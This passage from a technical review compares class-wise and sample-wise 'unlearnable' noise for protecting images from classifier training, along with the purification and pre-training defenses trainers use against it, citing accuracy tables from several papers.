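- Bit depth reduction allows fewer different levels for each value, so that nearby values become equal.

According to Yu, Wang and colleagues, none of these operations works against every kind of noise, and JPEG compression at a quality low enough to remove the noise badly damages the images. A trainer who doesn't know which noise an image carries would have to try each operation and need clean test images to compare them.

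Cai and colleagues tested a related method, the low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes across an image and discards the fast ones, on which most noise depends. They also combined the filter with JPEG compression at different quality settings. The table gives ResNet-18 accuracy in per cent and the forms that Cai and colleagues assign. Every column is for CIFAR-10 except the one marked CIFAR-100.

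| Noise | Form | No filter | Low-pass | Low-pass, CIFAR-100 | Low-pass and JPEG 50 | Low-pass and JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.66 | 90.41 | 63.20 | 86.09 | 82.24 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 16.42 | 23.56 | 28.64 | 69.07 | 81.93 |
| Synthetic | class-wise | 13.54 | 54.16 | 28.25 | 76.57 | 82.03 |
| Provably Unlearnable | class-wise | 10.62 | 23.60 | 56.23 | 31.73 | 54.84 |
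| FUSE | class-wise | 9.41 | 10.13 | 4.45 | 25.41 | 54.56 |
| Transferable | sample-wise | 10.03 | 52.16 | 58.64 | 56.25 | 59.53 |
| Game | sample-wise | 13.25 | 41.97 | 37.54 | 71.26 | 78.88 |

Neither kind survives these defenses consistently. On CIFAR-10, the filter hardly affected two of the class-wise methods besides FUSE but largely defeated synthetic noise. On CIFAR-100, Provably Unlearnable Examples lost nearly all its effect instead. At the strongest compression, accuracy with error-minimizing and synthetic noise came within half a point of accuracy with clean images compressed the same way. Compression at that quality also lowers accuracy on clean images by 12 points.

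FUSE, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, resists filtering because its generator is trained against it. Each training step removes a random band of frequencies and requires the noise in the remaining bands to keep the surrogate's loss low. Training also rewards noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies, and pushes the low- and high-frequency components of each noisy image to produce the same prediction. Without the random removal, accuracy after low-pass filtering rose from 10.13% to 57.35%. Without the energy reward or the matching of predictions, it rose only to 15.13% and 17.00%, respectively.

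FUSE keeps accuracy near random guessing under light JPEG compression, with 10.98% at quality 90 and 12.87% at quality 80. Cai and colleagues describe this protection as holding over a wide range of JPEG settings, but at quality 10 the trainer's network reached 54.56%. That was still the best result for a data owner among the methods compared at that quality.

### Removing noise with an autoencoder

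A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues limit how much information the code can carry, which they call a rate constraint. As the limit tightens, the rebuilt image loses the noise before it loses most of the picture. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoencoder's output was more accurate than one trained on JPEG-compressed images when both methods damaged the images equally. If the limit was too tight, accuracy fell again because the images lost too much of their content.

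They explain the effect with a calculation about a single feature in two classes. Let r be half the distance between the two class averages, divided by the spread within a class. The rate constraint penalises features whose distribution is far from a standard bell curve. For a feature with ratio r, they prove that this distance lies between

½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²).

At r = 1 it is at most 0.35. At r = 10 it is between 1.6 and 2.3, so preserving that feature uses much more of the allowance. Noise is a strong shortcut when it differs greatly between classes and varies little within them, so the autoencoder tends to remove the features that an effective poison depends on.

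By this reasoning, class-wise noise should be at least as easy to remove as sample-wise noise, because it doesn't vary within a class. Only the variation among the pictures themselves limits its r.

The complete method, D-VAE, also tries to reconstruct the noise so that the trainer can subtract it. It combines a learned code for each class, which can capture whatever the class shares, with a code for each image, which lets the estimate vary between images. The trainer estimates and subtracts the noise twice, then trains on the rebuilt images from the second round. Unlike methods based on diffusion models, D-VAE needs no additional clean images. Yu, Wang and colleagues report about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 84% for the best earlier method, and 75% on the ImageNet subset, up from 64%. The ImageNet result is four points below clean training.

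In 2026 tests, Cai and colleagues also found that D-VAE works on both forms of noise. After purification, ResNet-18 scored 91.42% with error-minimizing noise, 91.20% with synthetic noise and 91.77% with autoregressive noise, against 93.29% for purified clean images. It scored 12.23% with FUSE.

Cai and colleagues' comparison of purification methods can't show which form is more resistant, because its labels don't match its numbers. They call error-minimizing noise class-wise, and list 65.17% for it after Orthogonal Projection and 88.01% after the simple-network defence of Zhu and colleagues. But both figures are identical to the results published in 2023 for the sample-wise form.

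It is also doubtful that FUSE is class-wise because of how it responded to Orthogonal Projection. In the 2023 study, the method removed most of the effect of all four class-wise poisons, but test accuracy with FUSE was only 10.50%. If every bird image carried the same FUSE pattern, a linear model should have learned it. FUSE behaved more like the sample-wise noises that the method failed to remove.

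Cai and colleagues' result for adversarial training is the hardest to accept. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reportedly reached 10.80% accuracy when trained on FUSE images and 84.99% when trained on clean ones. The clean accuracy is close to what Huang and colleagues obtained at a radius of 8/255, so Cai and colleagues probably used the same radius. FUSE's budget is also 8/255, and by the midpoint argument, a network can't lower its worst-case loss by using the noise alone when the radius and budget are equal. Perhaps the search during training failed to find the changes that would have hidden the noise, or FUSE stopped the network from learning for some other reason. An independent test with a stronger search would show which.

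### Networks that have already learned from other pictures

Fine-tuning a network pre-trained on ImageNet often overcomes the noise without any countermeasure. *When Priors Backfire* attributes this to the pre-trained network's existing features for recognising animals and vehicles, which are easy to connect to the labels. A network trained from scratch lacks these features, so it learns the noise more easily than it learns to recognise birds and ships.

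Several measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. Test accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily as more of a ResNet-18's pre-trained layers were replaced with random ones. With error-minimizing noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch hardly changed during training, since the loss was soon close to zero. A pre-trained network's weights changed about as much as they did on clean images, and its training and test accuracy rose together.

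*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* locates most of the resistance in the early layers. It divides ResNet-18 into four blocks and compares training from random weights with fine-tuning a pre-trained network in which two blocks stay fixed. CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Noise | Random weights, all layers trained | Pre-trained, last two blocks fixed | Pre-trained, first two blocks fixed |
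|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Fixing the early blocks helped the trainer against all four kinds of noise, most of all autoregressive noise. Robust error-minimizing noise held up best of the four, although it was designed to withstand adversarial training rather than this defense.

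The owner could respond by computing the noise on a pre-trained surrogate. If the trainer starts from the same weights, this keeps accuracy down to 28%. If the trainer's weights were pre-trained on other data, accuracy rises to 45% or more. So the owner would have to guess which of many available networks the trainer will download.

### Two replies to pre-training, one of each form

BAIT, the method proposed in *When Priors Backfire*, uses class-wise noise and trains it to overrule the picture. It alternates between two tasks:

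1. Train a pre-trained surrogate in the normal way, with the bird pattern on birds and the label "bird".
2. Put the ship pattern on a bird photograph and change the pattern until the surrogate answers "ship".

Before each update of the pattern, the procedure copies the surrogate and trains the copy for a few more steps, so that the noise is evaluated on a network that has already adapted to it. The procedure also picks harder wrong classes over time, starting with the one that has the highest probability for the picture under the surrogate, then a random one, and finally the least likely one. A generator network produces the noise.

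This objective suits class-wise noise. The ship pattern has to make the model predict "ship" when added to any photograph, so it can't depend on details of one ship. A sample-wise pattern is fitted to one picture and doesn't have to work on others.

The table gives accuracy for a pre-trained ResNet-18 in which the trainer fine-tuned all layers:

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
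| None | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| Transferable | 82.72 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Synthetic | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| Game | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

On CIFAR-100, four of the older methods had almost no effect. Error-minimizing noise did better on SVHN, probably because features learned from photographs of animals and objects are less useful for house numbers. The sample-wise Game method looks strong on CIFAR-10 here, but a pre-trained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy against it. BAIT was the strongest in every column, though models trained on its data still reached 20.77% on CIFAR-100, far above random guessing.

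The training setup in these tests was also not very good. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 usually reaches about 94% accuracy, ten points more than the pre-trained network reached with the learning rate used here.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* proposes a sample-wise alternative called Shallow Semantic Camouflage. While the surrogate trains on the noisy images, a penalty keeps the output of its early layers close to a fixed reference network's output for the clean images. The comparison uses Gram matrices, which describe texture by recording how strongly each pair of a layer's channels responds together. Noise that works under this penalty is meant to look enough like natural texture to pass through a trainer's fixed early layers and mislead the later ones.

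With random weights, the method gave 12.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as older methods. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 whose early layers stayed fixed, it gave 32.96%, while seven other methods gave between 46.88% and 66.77%. A harder test attached extra classifiers to the early layers during pre-training, which teaches those layers to respond more to the content of images. As the weight of these classifiers increased, accuracy rose from 44.95% to 55.29% with the method's own noise and from 66.47% to 80.57% with error-minimizing noise.

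BAIT's 14.40% and Shallow Semantic Camouflage's 32.96% come from different training setups, so they don't show that class-wise noise copes better with pre-training. In the BAIT tests the trainer retrained every layer, while in the Shallow Semantic Camouflage tests the trainer kept the early layers fixed, which is harder for the data owner. A direct comparison would test both kinds of noise on the same pre-trained networks, once with the early layers fixed and once with them trainable.

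## Can noise follow one rule per class and still differ from image to image?

Yes, several methods fall between class-wise and sample-wise perturbations. They fix something for the whole class, such as a central point or a formula, and let the rest vary from image to image. The data owner hopes this will keep the strong link between noise and label without leaving a pattern that a trainer can subtract from every photograph in the class.

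### Several patterns per class

In 2021, Huang and colleagues mixed class-wise patterns because users who each protect their own bird photographs may use different patterns, and an owner whose pattern has leaked may switch to a new one. They ran the class-wise procedure twice and gave each image one of its class's two patterns at random. Mixing the patterns weakened the poison, especially against Fast AutoAugment.

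Adding fresh random noise for each image to a single class pattern did not weaken the pattern under ordinary training, although no two images then had the same noise. The random part hardly interferes with the shared pattern. In the earlier rough calculation, each class lay about 1.2 from the midpoint between two class patterns, and random values between −8/255 and 8/255 move an image only about 0.02 along that line. The sum of the two can also reach 16/255 if it isn't clipped, which may be why this version was slightly stronger than the pattern alone, but Huang and colleagues don't say whether they clipped it.

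The random noise does little to hide the pattern from a trainer. Subtracting one leaked original from its poisoned copy gives the pattern plus that image's random noise, and averaging a few such differences from the same class would remove most of the noise.

Cosine similarity gives a rough idea of where a kind of noise lies between class-wise and sample-wise. If a class has k unrelated patterns and each image gets one at random, two images share a pattern with probability 1/k, so their average similarity is also about 1/k. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.1232 for sample-wise error-minimizing noise, so its 5,000 patterns per class are about as similar to each other as noise drawn from eight unrelated patterns. The same conversion gives 1.3 patterns for NTGA, about 40 for error-maximizing noise and more than 800 for autoregressive noise.

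### One patch in a different place each time

Huang and colleagues also kept the pattern the same within each class but varied its position, placing a small square of noise at a random spot in each image. While computing the noise, they chose a new random position at every step so that the patch would work anywhere in the image.

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image and can be placed in 289 positions. It lowered accuracy almost as much as noise on the whole image. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere, so they can probably detect a patch wherever it lies. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels had little effect. They cover only a sixteenth of the image, and if each pixel value changes by at most 8/255, their L2 norm is at most 0.43, compared with 1.74 for noise on the whole image.

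A moving patch should be harder to find by averaging, because the class average spreads it over all 289 positions. A trainer with a leaked original could still find it immediately, but would then have to locate the patch in every other image before subtracting it. That is more work but probably feasible.

### Synthetic noise: a cloud of patterns for each class

Yu and colleagues draw the patterns of a class from a cloud around a common centre. For a 32-by-32 image, their algorithm works as follows:

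1. Describe each pattern by a grid of 5 by 5 patches, so that it is a point with 25 coordinates.
2. For each image in the class, draw a random point from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. Multiply all the points of the class by a random matrix, which stretches the cloud in directions that differ from class to class.
4. Pick a corner of a 25-dimensional cube that no other class uses, and move the cloud there.
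5. Copy each of the 25 values into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and crop the resulting 40-by-40 pattern to 32 by 32.
6. Scale the pattern to a length of about 1.3 and add it to an image of that class.

All images of a class share the corner, but each has its own position in the cloud. If the corners are far enough apart, a flat boundary separates any two classes. Yu and colleagues limit the length of the whole pattern to preserve the variation within a class.

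The copying in step 5 is essential because trainers usually crop images at random. On CIFAR-10, the usual crop shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 81 possible positions. If every pixel had its own value, only one of those positions would leave the pattern where it was. With 8-by-8 patches, about half the pixels on average keep the same value after a shift. These random shifts probably explain why the noise failed when Yu and colleagues left out the copying.

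With the patches, the noise also worked in the WebFace test, where the network recognised the 50 protected people in 13.6% of their clean photographs, compared with 16% for error-minimizing noise.

Synthetic noise also falls between class-wise and sample-wise noise in how well it resists augmentation. Yu and colleagues measured test accuracy of 39.5% with Mixup and 24.4% with Fast AutoAugment, compared with 57.4% and 41.6% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise. Class-wise noise resisted augmentation even better in the 2021 tests by Huang and colleagues.

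In 2026, Cai and colleagues tested synthetic noise with a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes across an image and keeps abrupt ones. Accuracy stayed between 9.81% and 23.93% at all nine settings. The noise consists of patches that are flat inside but have sharp edges, which probably survive the filter. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, call these patterns nearly identical to class-wise patterns of 16 patches, so the variation between images seems to make little difference to a network or the person training it.

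### Autoregressive noise: a formula for each class

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues wanted noise that a trainer couldn't recover from the average image of a class. In their method, the images of a class share only a formula for computing each value of the noise from its neighbours. The method is called "autoregressive", a term from statistics for a series in which each value depends on earlier ones.

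As a simplified example, suppose the noise is a single row of values and the first two are random. Each later value follows a rule for its class. For birds, it is the average of the two values before it, and for ships, it repeats the value two places back.

| Class | Random start | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4, 0 | 4, 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Bird | −2, 6 | −2, 6, 2, 4, 3, 3.5 |
| Ship | 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 |
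| Ship | −2, 6 | −2, 6, −2, 6, −2, 6 |

The two bird patterns look unrelated, but the same test identifies both. In a bird pattern, each value after the first two is the average of the two values before it. In the first ship pattern, each of these values is 2 above or 2 below that average.

The real method uses a window of 3 by 3 pixels. Each class has eight coefficients for each of the three colours. For each image, the owner fills the first two rows and columns with random values, then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom. At each position, the bottom right value becomes a sum of the other eight, weighted by the class's coefficients. The owner then crops out the first four rows and columns, which include the random start, and scales the pattern to a length of 1.

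The test for a class is also a 3-by-3 filter, the kind convolutional networks use, with the eight coefficients and −1 in the last place. To show that such filters can recognise the noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand. It has one filter per class, finds each filter's largest response and chooses the class for which that response is smallest. Without any training, it correctly classified 5,000 noise patterns from each of ten rules.

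To find the rules, the researchers drew coefficients at random and scaled them to add up to 1, so that the filter also gives zero in flat areas. They discarded rules whose values grew without limit, and rules whose noise barely triggered the filter of a class whose rule they had already chosen. The search took about 11 hours for ten classes, but an owner can reuse the rules. The same ten rules lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN, 11.75% on CIFAR-10 and 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger photographs.

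Autoregressive noise also worked on networks where class-wise random noise of the same length failed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 scored 12.35% with autoregressive noise and 81.98% with class-wise random noise. EfficientNet scored 13.47% and 86.89%, and a vision transformer scored 19.66% and 74.47%. The researchers were surprised that the noise worked on the vision transformer because they had designed it for convolutional networks.

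Augmentation hardly helped. ResNet-18 reached 11.40% accuracy with Mixup and 11.90% with Cutout. Mixup weakens the noise in each image, but a filter that outputs zero for a pattern also outputs zero for a fainter copy of it.

These comparisons favour autoregressive noise somewhat, because a limit on length lets it change a few values a lot. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scaled it so that no value changed by more than 8/255, accuracy rose to 20.49%. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.5, half the length of the noise, removed the noise's effect, with ResNet-18 reaching 81.27%, the same as with clean images.

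### Why a linear model cannot find the rule

The random start values are as likely to be negative as positive. Each later value is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so flipping the signs of the start values flips the sign of every value in the pattern. In the example, a start of −4 and 0 gives −4, 0, −2, −1, −1.5, −1.25, which is the first bird pattern with its signs flipped. The average noise of a class over thousands of images is therefore close to zero.

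A linear classifier fails for the same reason. Reversing a pattern reverses its effect on the difference between the "bird" and "ship" scores. A classifier that labels both a bird pattern and its opposite as "bird" must therefore score "bird" above "ship" when there is no noise. To label a ship pattern and its opposite correctly as well, it would have to score "ship" above "bird" when there is no noise, which is a contradiction. This explains why linear models labelled so few autoregressive patterns correctly, and why Orthogonal Projection, which relies on a linear model, had no effect on them.

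### Blurring each class with its own filter

*CUDA* blurs the images instead of adding noise. For each class, the owner draws a random 3-by-3 filter with one entry equal to 1 and the others between 0 and 0.3. The owner applies the filter to every image of the class and divides each result by its largest value to keep the values between 0 and 1.

The same filter changes every picture differently. In one dimension, the filter [0.2, 1, 0.2] turns the row 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 into 0, 20, 100, 20, 0. It turns a flat row of 50s into a flat row of 70s, and the division largely corrects this brightening. The blur therefore changes edges the most, and edges are in different places in each photograph.

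ResNet-18 scored 18.48% on CIFAR-10 when each class's training images had their own blur filter, but 90.47% when all ten classes had the same one. The loss of detail therefore did little harm, and the network must have learned which filter went with which label. It scored 99.91% when the test images also had their own class's blur, and 2.53% when they had the next class's blur.

*CUDA* explains this with a simple model, in which the images of two classes form bell-shaped clouds around μ and −μ. For clean images, the best boundary between the classes is the linear rule μᵀx = 0. Blurring class y (1 or −1) with the filter [a_y, 1, a_y] multiplies each image by a matrix A_y. The best boundary for the blurred images is then

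xᵀ(A₋₁⁻² − A₁⁻²)x + bᵀx + c = 0,

where b and c depend on the two filters and, in the case of b, on μ. If both classes have the same filter, the quadratic term and c vanish and the rule is linear again. With different filters, the best rule also uses the way neighbouring values vary together, which differs between the classes only because of the blur. For any μ other than zero and any filter for one class, the paper proves that some filter for the other makes this rule less accurate on clean images than the original.

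*CUDA* uses a two-dimensional plot of the changes to show that they are not linearly separable. Yet Zhu and colleagues' linear model labelled nearly all of the blurred images correctly. Both findings can hold, because the plot shows only the changes, while the linear model received whole images. The dark edges that filtering leaves on many images may have helped it.

Adversarial training did not undo the effect of the blur, and training with larger radii worked less well. ResNet-18 reached 44.40% accuracy at a radius of 4/255, 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. One reason is that the blur changes the images far more than noise within 8/255 does. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, found that the blur's change to a CIFAR-10 image had an average length of 6.63, compared with 1.72 for class-wise noise with four patches. The blur is also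 visible, so the owner has to accept worse pictures in exchange for this resistance.

### Sharpening the blur away

Kim and Sandoval-Segura countered the blur with two ordinary image operations. They first sharpened each image, which increases the difference between a pixel and its neighbours. Their filter multiplies each pixel by about 2.5 and subtracts about 0.375 of each of its four adjacent pixels. They drew new numbers for each image so that images of the same class would not all change in the same way. They then split the image into waves of different frequencies and kept only the lowest.

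The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.34 | 74.41 | 81.76 |
| Blurred | 23.25 | 17.33 | 2.68 |
| Blurred, then random sharpening | 29.01 | 27.27 | 6.34 |
| Blurred, then frequency filter | 37.48 | 21.06 | 40.84 |
| Blurred, then fixed sharpening and frequency filter | 72.60 | 50.87 | 42.58 |
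| Blurred, then random sharpening and frequency filter | 78.53 | 53.33 | 43.08 |

Neither operation worked well alone on the two CIFAR datasets, but combining them recovered most of the lost accuracy. Randomness mattered less than the method's inventors suggest, since fixed sharpening gave 72.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet images, the frequency filter accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and accuracy was still only about half that of clean training.

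The filters [0.1, 1, 0.1] and [0.3, 1, 0.3] show why removing fine detail helps. After correcting for brightness, the first filter keeps 67% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, and the second keeps 25%. For a wave that repeats every eight pixels, they keep 95% and 89%. The two classes differ much more in fine detail than in gradual changes, so a network that receives only the gradual changes has less information to tell the filters apart. Sharpening presumably restores some of the contrast that the blur removed.

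Kim and Sandoval-Segura chose the share of waves to keep for each dataset: 30% for CIFAR-10, 40% for CIFAR-100 and 5% for the ImageNet subset. A trainer would need some clean images to make the same choice.

*CUDA* acknowledges that leaked originals would also weaken the protection, and suggests that owners delete their clean copies. One leaked bird photograph may be enough to work out the filter for birds, because the filter has nine unknown values and each pixel away from the edge gives one equation per colour. Reversing the blur would still be less exact than subtracting a pattern, because blurring destroys some detail.

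### One pixel per class

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) introduced an extreme class-wise method. For each class, the owner chooses one pixel position and one colour, based on how far the colour lies from the class's average at that position. The owner then gives that pixel the chosen colour in every image of the class. This method stores only five numbers per class, two for the position and three for the colour.

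Setting the same pixel to the same color in every image of a class still changes each image by a different amount. If the pixel's red value becomes 255, it rises by 225 in an image where it was 30 and by 55 where it was 200. The network learns the altered pixel, which is identical across the class. Kim and Sandoval-Segura altered clean test images in the same way, and a network trained on the poison scored 86.33% when the pixel matched the image's class but 0.86% when it belonged to the next class.

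Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe the one-pixel method and class-wise blurring as more resistant to adversarial training and augmentation than noise with a strict size limit. The size of the change is the likely reason. In the one-pixel method, the altered pixel differs from the original by 0.68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more than twenty times the usual adversarial radius of 8/255, so the search during adversarial training can barely reduce it.

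Removing the pixel is much easier than training a model well with it present, because the pixel is always in the same place. Orthogonal Projection, for example, removes most of its effect. A trainer could also look for a pixel whose colour is the same in every image of a class and replace it using the neighbouring pixels.

### Does repetition or simplicity make noise removable?

All of these methods produce noise simple enough for a network to learn quickly, but they differ widely in how much the images of a class share. The table's last column shows how many numbers specify the shared part for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

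| Method | Same for the whole class | Different for each image | Numbers for ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise pattern | the pattern | nothing | 30,720 |
| Moving patch, 16 by 16 | the patch | its position | 7,680 |
| Synthetic noise | centre and shape of the cloud | position in the cloud | about 6,500 |
| Autoregressive noise | 24 coefficients | random start | 240 |
| Class-wise blur | the filter | the picture it blurs | 90 |
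| One-pixel Shortcut | position and colour | the value it replaces | 50 |

Although autoregressive noise and the one-pixel method both follow short rules, projection removes one-pixel noise far more easily, and autoregressive noise was among the most resistant of all the poisons in that test. The degree of repetition is a better guide than the length of the rule to how well projection works. By the measure above, NTGA corresponds to about 1.3 patterns per class, error-minimizing noise to 8, error-maximizing noise to 40 and autoregressive noise to 800. After projection, accuracy was 82%, 65%, 15% and 13%, respectively. Four kinds of noise are too few to establish a law, and the error-maximizing noise may not have been exactly the same in both measurements.

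Projection can't handle autoregressive noise by removing more directions, because the noise can take up too many of them. Ten class-wise patterns take up only ten of an image's 3,072 directions. With autoregressive noise, the first two rows and columns of a pattern determine the rest, which leaves 124 free values per colour, or 372 for each class. Removing every direction that the ten rules allow could take out up to 3,720, more than the image has, so nothing of the picture would remain. The trainer could remove only the bird directions from images labelled "bird", but this would leave a new mark on the class, as subtracting class averages did.

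A short rule helps a trainer who has examples of it. Wang and colleagues' bridge model removed autoregressive noise almost completely when its training pairs came from the same dataset as the protected images, but not when they came from another dataset. The model may have learned the particular formulas in its examples and been unable to handle others.

The success of averaging, subtraction or projection therefore depends on whether the noise repeats, but noise that follows a simple rule is still vulnerable to a trainer who has seen the rule applied or guessed its type. Kim and Sandoval-Segura raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.25% to 78.53% knowing only that the owner had blurred the images, without working out any of the ten blur filters.
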